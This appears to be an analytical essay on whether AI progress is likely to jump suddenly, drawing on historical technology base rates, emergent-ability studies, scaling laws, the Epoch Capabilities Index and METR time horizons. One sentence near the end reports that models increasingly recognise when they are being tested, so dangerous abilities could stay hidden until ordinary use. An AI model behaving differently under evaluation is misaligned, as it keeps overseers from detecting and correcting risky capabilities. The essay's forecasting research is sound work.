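To avoid choosing technologies because they seemed to jump, Sempere took 50 from Wikipedia's list of articles on the history of technology, which includes condoms, roller coasters and candle making alongside aviation and nuclear weapons. He read about each one, usually on Wikipedia, and relied on his own judgement instead of fitting trends. This let him include technologies without good numerical records, but he warned that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them.

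Sempere thought that 19 of the 50 technologies had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big, or 24% of the sample. They were in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. He guessed that a third of the 12 (four technologies, or 8% of the sample) would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust jump. He suspected that the standard was too strict, because it excludes real jumps that were poorly recorded, such as the fall in book prices after Gutenberg.

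An AI Impacts researcher commented that this method was useful because the group's own investigation had given no evidence about how common jumps are overall. The 32% figure covers technologies that had already passed an initial check for likely jumps, whereas Sempere was estimating the share of all technologies that would pass such a check.

The researcher then compared the two lists. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which he had called plausibly big jumps. The group had found large, robust jumps in three. Three out of seven is about 43%, slightly more than the third Sempere had assumed. Using that figure would raise his estimate from four technologies to about five. Sempere replied that with only eight cases, three jumps was about what one would expect if the true figure were 32%.

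The researcher's more important point was that a broad category is more likely to contain a jump somewhere, even if jumps are rare. "Robotics" contains many technologies and "condoms" very few. AI may be a broad category too, in which case the higher figure would apply, but many of its jumps might be irrelevant to safety. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer, for example, would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics. Sempere checked his own data and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones, though medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad categories.

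In a later discussion, Sempere objected that people were using 5% as the base rate when his own figure was much higher. A gradualist accepted 24% as reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but said the dispute was about a jump at one particular point, when AI first reaches roughly human level. Both figures can be right. For example, if a jump were equally likely to fall in any of five stages of a field's development, a 24% chance overall would mean only about a 5% chance for a given stage.

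The gradualist also went through Sempere's 12 big jumps. Petroleum use may have risen suddenly, but this happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one. The type of transistor Sempere had in mind was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and another participant cited data showing that computations per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate when it appeared. That left nuclear weapons, printing, rockets and probably aluminium as the kind of jump that might matter for AI. This is again about four technologies in 50, although both people relied on quick judgements.

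### The chance of a jump within ten years

The share of technologies that ever jump isn't enough to forecast a jump within a given period, because some technologies waited centuries. Sempere calculated how long each technology with a big jump had waited for its first one, counting from its invention or from 1750, whichever came later. Excluding printing, which jumped before 1750, the average wait was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance each year. If *s* is the share of technologies that ever jump and *r* is the yearly chance for those that do, the probability of a jump within ten years is *s* × (1 − (1 − *r*)^10).

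For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of a large and robust jump to 30%, at 2% a year. He said he relied on his experience as a forecaster rather than a principled method. One reason for the increase was that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 might have been a jump. Other participants disputed this, saying that GPT-3 had followed the existing trend in how well models predict text.

| Setting | Share that ever jump | Yearly chance if so | Chance within ten years |
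|---|---|---|---|
| Large and robust jumps | 8% | 1% | 0.8% |
| All big jumps | 24% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Sempere's adjustment for AI | 30% | 2% | 5.5% |

The largest figure is about seven times the smallest, and most of the difference comes from Sempere's adjustment for AI. The historical figure is less than 1% if we count only large and robust jumps. Justifying a figure above 5% requires evidence about AI, as the gradualists say.

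But the historical figures depend heavily on when we start counting. In Sempere's data, aviation begins in 630 BC and has its first big jump in 1902, a wait of 2,532 years, or 152 years if we count from 1750. If we count every technology from its actual beginning, the average wait is 1,055 years and the yearly chance falls to about 0.1%. The ten-year probability of a big jump is then about 0.2% instead of 2.3%.

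AI's own history could also lower the estimate. Suppose there is a 24% chance that AI is the kind of technology that jumps, that such technologies have a 1% chance of a big jump each year, and that AI has gone 70 years without one. A technology of that kind would have about a 49% chance of going that long without a big jump, so the chance that AI is one falls from 24% to about 14%, and the ten-year probability of a jump falls to 1.3%. Someone who thinks AI has already had a big jump, perhaps with GPT-3, can't make this adjustment and might reasonably raise the estimate instead.

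The results change even more if we count new records instead of years. Across AI Impacts' trends, large and robust jumps happened at an average rate of about 0.1% a year, or 1% over ten years, but they made up 1.4% of all new data points. If there is one new record a year on an AI measure, a 1.4% chance per record gives about a 13% chance over ten years. The 13% figure is much higher because many of the old records stood for decades or centuries, whereas AI developers release new systems frequently.

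It isn't obvious which figure is better. If jumps come from new inventions, the number of attempts seems more relevant than the number of years. But many new records in AI are small improvements to existing systems, and these are probably less likely to be jumps than a new kind of ship was. Both rates are also likely to be too high, since AI Impacts chose its trends because they had jumps. The same set of trends could therefore be used to support a prior of 1% or 10%, even before we consider any facts about AI.

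### Smooth curves found afterwards

One commenter on Sempere's study thought the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress was nearly useless for AI risk. He argued that with enough hindsight, archival research and possible measures, someone can make almost any development look continuous. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, but the pandemic did not feel continuous to most people. It doesn't help much if a few specialists were watching a number rise without knowing what it would lead to. He suggested asking whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decisions. For example, progress in shipbuilding may have been gradual in Europe, but it would not have seemed so to the Aztecs.

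Sempere answered that he hadn't explained jumps away. He had classed radar as a big jump even though engineers built several successively better versions during the Second World War, and he noted that German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. If he had been explaining jumps away, his count of 12 out of 50 (24%) would be too low. He conceded that the criticism might apply to parts of AI Impacts' work, such as its treatment of printing.

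This reply defends Sempere's count reasonably well, but the objection is stronger against studies that fit curves. AI Impacts found no jumps in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, using a trend whose growth rate kept increasing. Even the gradualist who criticised Sempere's list said he wouldn't have chosen that curve before seeing the data. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit 1 year ahead of the trend for travelling around the world if travel time falls by a fixed amount each year, and 27.5 years ahead if it falls by a fixed percentage. Under the first assumption, travel times would eventually be negative.

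Hindsight can make past progress look sudden as well as gradual. A researcher who searches for abrupt graphs will find some, and can usually define a measure on which a famous invention looks sudden. So the objection is a good reason to distrust any count of jumps that uses measures chosen after the event, whichever side it favours. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the measure and the curve in advance, but neither study could do that for past technologies.

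The commenter's question about the Aztecs is different, and perhaps more important for governments. A group can face a sudden change because it wasn't paying attention or because someone else had been making steady progress out of sight. Neither study estimates how often this happens.

### Later work

More recent research has mostly reused these counts or asked a slightly different question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its base rate from Grace's investigation and concludes that large jumps are rare in areas where people are working hard to improve performance. Its explanation, much like Shulman's, is that overall progress is the sum of many contributions. It makes an exception for a large enough paradigm shift, which could create new problems to work on and a very different rate of progress, so it too allows for the kind of discovery that made nuclear weapons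 possible.

Other studies find that progress on individual measures is often uneven. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) cites 2005 work by Sood and Tellis in which the performance of 14 technologies in four markets rose in steps, with little improvement in between. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) examines nine areas of science and technology, using data that include 10,439 algorithms on 385 AI tasks. It attributes the uneven pace to a mix of radical new approaches and gradual refinements.

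These findings count against the view that every measure improves smoothly. They don't imply that jumps are common in AI Impacts' sense, because AI Impacts excludes bursts of progress that only make up for earlier stagnation. Each of the 385 AI tasks is also a narrow measure, and gradualists already expect abrupt improvements on narrow measures. A study would challenge the low base rate directly only if it found large jumps on broad measures that many people were already trying to improve.

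## Whether abilities appear suddenly as AI models grow

In AI Impacts' records, jumps were more common on narrow product features than on measures of what people wanted from a technology. Researchers can study this pattern more closely in language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text, because developers often train families of models that differ mainly in size. As the models in a family grow, their average error in predicting text falls very smoothly, but their scores on particular tasks are less regular. On some tasks, the smaller models do no better than guessing and a larger one does far better.

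If dangerous abilities can appear suddenly, developers may get little warning. The steep rises also seem to favour the discontinuity view, though how sudden they look depends partly on how researchers score the task and how many model sizes they test. A steep rise on one task may also be weak evidence about AI in general.

### Scaling laws

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss measures its prediction error. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 90% gives 0.11 and 99% gives 0.01. Researchers average this loss over a large amount of text.

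A scaling law is an equation that relates the loss to the resources used in training. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and *D* is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the constants from models they have already trained. The first two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The last term, *e*, is the error that remains however large they get.

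Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a simpler version of the formula predicts the error *L* from the amount of computation, *C*, alone: L(C) = c/C^γ + h. If γ is 0.05, ten times as much computation removes about 11% of the error above the floor *h*, and seven tenfold increases remove about 55%. The returns diminish predictably. Researchers have found that such curves hold while computation grows by more than seven orders of magnitude.

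A smooth fall in average loss doesn't guarantee that each skill improves smoothly. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on being able to add, and a model goes from giving the correct digit a 10% probability to giving it nearly 100%. The model could hardly add before and now adds almost perfectly, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0002, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve.

The curve could even consist entirely of such changes. Eric Michaud and others have hypothesized that text prediction consists of many separate subtasks, and that larger networks have room to learn more of them. If a model learns thousands of small skills suddenly but at different sizes, the total will still look smooth because the jumps average out, as Shulman expected the contributions of thousands of researchers to do. So scaling laws are good evidence that general text prediction improves steadily,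 but weak evidence about when a model will acquire a particular skill.

### Abilities that appear between two sizes

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay close to what guessing would achieve until models reach a certain size, and then rise well above that level. They collected cases from several model families, mostly on tasks where the model sees a few worked examples in its instructions and then answers a new question.

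They also sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. Their appendix lists 67 tasks as emergent, 58 as improving smoothly and 45 as tasks where no model beat guessing. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were noisy or unrelated to model size. Deciding what counts as close to guessing took some judgement, so they labelled a task emergent only if two of them agreed.

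About a third of the tasks showed a steep rise, which is too many to dismiss as oddities. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which tasks did. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of these tasks, although some of the earliest known examples came from arithmetic.

But the models they compared were often very far apart in size. Their figures for training computation show how large the gaps were:

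| Task | First model clearly above guessing | Next smaller model in the family | Ratio of training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 1.9 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, 175 billion | 13 billion | 14 |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 62 billion | 8.7 |
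| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | Gopher, 280 billion | 7.1 billion | 43 |
| The same exam questions | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 7.1 billion | 66 |

A score that rose gradually over a 66-fold increase in computation would look like a sudden jump if nobody had tested a model in between. The first row is harder to explain this way, because the score began to rise within a single doubling of computation.

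These rises are also not jumps in the sense of years of progress happening at once. OpenAI trained the different sizes of GPT-3 as parts of one project, so the difference between the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions shows the effect of size, not how far the field advanced in a given period.

Whether an ability appears also depends on factors other than a model's size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat random guessing when larger models from two other families did not, even though it had used less training computation. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and differences in design might be responsible. One method of training models to follow instructions at first seemed to help only at about 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got a similar result with 11 billion. If the size at which an ability appears can fall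 this much, a forecaster who looks only at size could predict the ability too early or too late.

Experts can easily misread a model's failure, as the word-meaning task in the table shows. When GPT-3 did no better than guessing, its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later succeeded with broadly the same kind of design and about eight times as much computation, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier flat scores that language models could never do the task.

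### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden rises in test scores come from how researchers score the answers. Many tests give no credit for partly correct answers, so a model can improve a great deal before its score rises.

For example, suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get every one right, and its errors on different steps are independent. The chance of success is the accuracy on each step raised to the tenth power.

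| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

If a task takes ten steps, a model that gets each step right half the time would probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, since the chance of no successes is about 91%. Its developers might conclude that it had no ability, even though its accuracy per step was already 50%. Raising that accuracy from 80% to 99% looks like a modest improvement, but it raises the success rate on whole tasks from 11% to 90%.

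Schaeffer and colleagues made the same argument with a scaling law. They assumed that the loss on each token falls smoothly as a model grows. The probability of getting a token right is exp(−loss), so the probability of getting *T* tokens right is about exp(−*T* × loss). The second formula isn't exact because errors on neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

Under the formula, going from 10% to 90% success requires the loss per token to fall by a factor of about 22, whatever the number of tokens. A longer task delays the rise but doesn't shorten the range over which it happens. If the loss on the task halved each time the model doubled in size, this rise would require a model about 22 times as large. If the loss halved only when the model quadrupled in size, the model would have to be about 480 times as large. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore make a rise look surprising, but on this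 account the rise still requires a much larger model, and it looks instantaneous mainly when the tested models are far apart in size.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four sizes of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing scoring, the abilities seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

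Next they examined published BIG-Bench results. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics ever showed an emergent ability, and two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One of these metrics gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct multiple-choice option its highest probability. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. But when the researchers rescored the same multiple-choice tasks for Google's LaMDA models using the probabilities the models had given, the sudden rises disappeared.

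"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also showed that the choice of metric can create sudden rises where nobody had reported any. A small image-recognition network improves smoothly as it grows, but its ability seems to appear suddenly if it gets credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row. The paper warned that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few abrupt curves might appear by chance.

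This is strong evidence that scoring can produce the effect, and that it did so in several well-known cases. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper makes the weaker claim that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and it doesn't rule out that language models can have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

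### What the scoring explanation leaves open

Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation in 2022. For six emergent tasks, they found that the loss improved even while the scores stayed close to guessing, which is consistent with what Schaeffer and colleagues later argued. But when Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, the steep rises remained.

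They also found a reason why multiple-choice scores might stay flat for so long. As the models grew, their probabilities for the correct and wrong answers changed similarly until they diverged at a certain size. A small model could therefore be getting better at predicting what an answer looks like without getting better at choosing between answers. For such a task, you can't tell from the falling loss when the choices will improve.

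Changing the metric doesn't always remove emergence. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) replaced accuracy with a continuous score based on probabilities and still found emergence on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (the exam questions in the earlier table) and a test of common sense.

Some tasks may also require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, which are successive stages of processing. The paper presents this as a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim. It does show that true thresholds can exist, but the threshold depends on the problem's difficulty, so a test that mixed easy and hard versions would probably show a series of small steps instead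 of one large one.

Even if scoring fully explained the jumps, that wouldn't make the practical effects gradual. As Snell and colleagues point out, the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing. A program with one fatal bug doesn't run, and a cyberattack that gets through nine of ten defences fails. If the ten steps in the table made up such an attack, almost none of the first model's attempts would succeed, while 90% of the last model's would. The smooth middle column would be a useful warning only if someone was measuring it.

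How abrupt the change is in practice also depends on whether people can try again. If each attempt has an 11% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 69% chance of producing at least one success. If each has a 0.1% chance, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance. So when attempts are quick and inexpensive and successes are easy to recognise, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check, an ability becomes useful long before it is reliable, and the transition is more gradual than the success rate suggests. When a single failure would do serious harm or alert the other side, the ability may have little practical use, and show little sign of danger, until it is highly reliable.

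A boat that improves gradually can still suddenly become able to reach the next island, and an AI model can become able to do a task in the same way. The scoring critique shows that forecasters may be able to see the model's gradual improvement, but it doesn't show that the effects will be smaller once the model can do the task.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Once models do clearly better than guessing on a task, forecasters can often predict how they will improve. Snell and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI predicted performance for a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation. It is harder to predict when progress will begin if every available model still scores no better than guessing.

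Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, which means giving a model further training on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuning lets weaker models perform above chance, and that the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They described the score on a task with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

Score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

*L* is the model's loss, *B* is the starting score, *A* is the slope after the bend, and *E* is the loss at which the score begins to rise. The researchers measured how *E* changed with the amount of fine-tuning data. They then extrapolated to the few examples that would fit in a model's instructions to predict when a model would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

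They made predictions from models with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. They also removed the strongest of the small models step by step to see how early the method worked. The table converts their results into warning times, on the illustrative assumption that developers quadruple their training computation each year.

| Test | How far ahead the method worked, in training computation | Warning time at fourfold growth a year |
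|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

A year's warning would be valuable, and nobody could make these predictions from the flat scores. But the researchers say their results fall far short of the 1,000-fold range achieved for abilities that are already visible, which would give about five years' warning at the same rate. On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed even though the method had succeeded with weaker models.

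The method also predicts only when a score will start to rise, not how steeply. It requires someone to have thought of the ability beforehand and to have suitable examples for fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues add that it may not work for models with a different design, or for tasks where an AI has to combine many skills. They tried it on a difficult programming test, on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that progress would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because the largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

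Ruan and colleagues avoided training new models by collecting the scores of 77 publicly available ones on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A single underlying measure of general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three measures explained about 97%. They then used these measures to predict scores on other tasks, including four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

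The researchers usually fitted their equations to the 47 models trained with no more computation than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and tested the predictions on the 30 trained with more. With so many models to plot, the apparent jumps became smooth S-shaped curves, and the researchers could often use models that did only slightly better than guessing to predict where a curve would turn upwards. They published their equations in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions still held for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Publishing the equations first makes this result much more convincing, since the researchers couldn't have chosen a curve to fit the new scores.

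The method is less useful for long-range forecasting than these results suggest. To predict how Llama 3.1 will do on one task, you need its scores on other tasks, which nobody has until the model exists. Ruan and colleagues found that their general measures rise steadily with computation within a family of models, so a forecaster could estimate the scores in advance. But families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability, and the researchers' forecasts were much worse when based on computation alone.

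Later reviews haven't resolved the disagreement. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found it unclear whether anyone could reliably predict specific capabilities far in advance. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly concluded that overall capability improves predictably with scale but that it is hard to predict when a particular ability will appear. It noted some progress on such predictions. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that these abilities are difficult to foresee by extrapolating from smaller models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes their suddenness as contested.

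In the 2026 edition of the safety report, Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computation while it works out an answer. This may also be making prediction harder, because a forecast based on the loss after initial training leaves these improvements out. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until it appeared in ordinary use, and then seem sudden even if it had developed gradually.

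### From one task to general capability

A steep rise on one task is very weak evidence about AI capability in general, so on its own it does little to support either a low or a high prior for a decisive jump. Such rises are common even when general text prediction improves smoothly. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has a 32% chance of showing a steep rise if general capability is improving smoothly, which is roughly the share in BIG-Bench, and a 40% chance if general capability is about to jump. Seeing a steep rise then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and would raise a 5% prior to about 6%. We also can't multiply the ratios for dozens of tasks, because the results come from the same models and scoring rules and so aren't independent.

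Sudden improvement on many unrelated tasks at once would be much stronger evidence of a jump in general capability than sudden improvement on one. Ruan and colleagues found that a few general measures explain most of the differences between models. If so, a jump in general capability should show up on most tests at once. A sudden improvement on one test while the rest follow their usual trends is more likely to come from the scoring, the spacing of the models or a feature of that task. This supports the gradualists' claim that narrow measures jump more easily than broad ones.

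Someone who expects a jump can reply that the 77 models were all built in broadly similar ways, so the regularities among them may not hold for a system based on a new idea, the kind Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. This seems right, because scaling laws and the studies of emergence cover what happens when developers scale up roughly the same methods. We can't use them to estimate how likely a new method is or how much better it would be.

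Another reply is that general capability may itself depend on getting many steps right. To carry out a research project alone, an AI might have to make 1,000 decisions without a fatal mistake. At 99% reliability per decision, it would almost never succeed. At 99.9% it would succeed about 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90%. If reliability improves steadily, AI could therefore become able to do a large class of valuable work fairly quickly.

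But real projects differ in length, and people can catch some of the mistakes. An AI that is 99% reliable on each step would complete 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of hundred-step ones, so it could do useful shorter work before it could manage the longest projects. Researchers can track this progress by measuring time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete. The effect would be sudden only if most of the value lay in tasks of about the same length.

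A jump on a narrow task matters most if the skill is a bottleneck for many others. The closest example in this research is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Wei and colleagues reported that asking for these steps gave no advantage until a model was trained with about 10^23 operations, after which it improved performance on mathematical word problems and other reasoning tasks. Bengio and colleagues find that letting models use more computation to generate such steps has since brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

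Yet even these gains were partly predictable. Using only models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2, Ruan and colleagues could predict fairly accurately how much writing out their reasoning would improve stronger models' performance on mathematics problems. This supports the gradualists, though the prediction came after other researchers had discovered the technique and shown that it worked. Nobody could have used the method to forecast the value of chain-of-thought reasoning before someone thought of trying it.

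## Whether measured AI progress contains jumps

Chain-of-thought reasoning began as a prompting technique. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first model trained specifically to reason this way. If AI progress has included a jump in general capability, o1-preview is a natural place to look for it, because the new training helped with many kinds of task at once.

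To check for jumps, we need a measure that covers a lot of what AI can do and goes back several years. The two best candidates are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, and the time horizons published by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Neither contains anything close to a ten-year jump. Both show a trend break in 2024, and there are signs of another since late 2025.

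### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, built the index from nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A plain average of the scores wouldn't work, because few models take every test and the older tests become too easy. Epoch instead uses a form of item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for comparing people who sat different exams. Its researchers assume that every model has an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and look for the values that best fit all the scores. In the simplest version:

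expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. One unit more ability raises this to 73%, and two units to 88%. Suppose model A scores 88% on an old test and 50% on a new one. The new test is then two units harder. If model B takes only the new test and scores 73%, it must be one unit better than A and should score about 95% on the old test.

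This lets Epoch compare models that have few tests in common, but the resulting units don't correspond to anything outside the tests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as the trade-off for combining so many benchmarks. Gregory Lewis makes a stronger objection in *General capability* (2026), comparing the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Benchmarks may be able to rank models but not measure how much better one is than another.

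### The largest early step

According to figures in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024, a rise of about 3.3 points a year. Twelve weeks later, o1-preview scored 5.9 points higher. That gain would have taken about 1.8 years at the earlier rate, so o1-preview was a jump of roughly one and a half years ahead of the trend.

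But 3.3 points a year describes an unusually slow period between two particular models. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives an average of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The size of the jump depends heavily on which rate we use:

| Rate of progress assumed | Time needed for 5.9 points | Jump after subtracting twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 points a year | 21 months | 19 months |
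| 8 points a year | 9 months | 6 months |
| 15 points a year | 5 months | 2 months |

There may have been no jump. A line that starts at GPT-4 and rises 8 points a year reaches about 138 by September 2024, slightly above o1-preview's 135.9. If that line is the right trend, o1-preview only made up for a slow year, which AI Impacts wouldn't count as a jump. But GPT-4 may have been ahead of the trend, in which case the line starts too high.

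The full version of o1 followed twelve weeks later and scored 142.3, a second step of about the same size. By AI Impacts' convention, two surprising points in a row begin a new trend. Even if we treat both steps as a single advance and use the slowest rate, the jump equals only a little over three years of progress.

### A trend break, and perhaps a second one

Epoch AI concludes that progress sped up and stayed faster. It finds that the best score on the index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested for acceleration by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed an acceleration, and two separate straight lines described those three most accurately. This fits a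 lasting change of pace better than a steadily curving trend, but separate lines don't have to meet, so there could also be a small jump where one ends and the other begins. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* also notes that its method looks for a single break, whereas a real acceleration might be more gradual.

Progress has since stayed close to the faster trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, and Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. The confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about five months of progress at the faster rate. An apparent jump equal to two or three months of progress could therefore be entirely measurement error.

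Anthropic's internal data may show a different pattern. METR spent 11 weeks examining it, and Zvi quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

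At 1.9 times the old rate, a company gets 0.9 years further ahead of the old trend each year, so it would need about 11 years to get ten years ahead. A near-doubling in the pace of progress, which many people would find alarming, therefore doesn't look like a jump on AI Impacts' measure.

The data includes three models that, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, are better than any the public has seen. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model in spring 2026, with no other change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. A trend break visible within a company can therefore look like a jump to outsiders, because they see fewer of its models.

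Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding covers one company and tasks with clear measures of success, so it is weaker evidence of a trend break than the 2024 acceleration, which appears in public data from the whole field.

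### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon to give benchmark results a meaning in human terms. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, usually about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of its 228 tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure instead. It then runs each AI system on the tasks and fits a curve:

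ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* minutes, and METR estimates *a* and *b* from the results. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the right-hand side is zero. If *a* is 6 and *b* is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the system would succeed on about 29% of two-hour tasks and 13% of four-hour ones. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI takes.

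Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3.5 could do 30-second tasks, GPT-4 four-minute tasks, o1 40-minute tasks and GPT-5 three-hour tasks. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. If task length normally doubles every four months, Opus 4.6 was two months ahead of the trend.

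But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A true value of 66 hours would have meant a jump of about a year's worth of progress, while 5 hours would have meant no progress since GPT-5.2. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The measurement was noisy because Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate an upper limit.

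The problem got worse in May, when METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos at 16 hours or more and said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything higher. A model ten times better might have received the same result, so METR's chart could have hidden a jump for several months. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks were too easy only at a 50% success rate, and that they could still measure much better performance at 80% or 95%. He also pointed out that Mythos was not far from the trend on the broader ECI.

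METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Astra was almost exactly on trend, since starting from 12 hours in February and doubling every four months gives about 40 hours in September, when Astra came out.

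The doubling time seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that affects all the horizons equally can't create a jump, but one that grows with task length could change the trend. ErnestScribbler says that testing for this would require METR to release more data.

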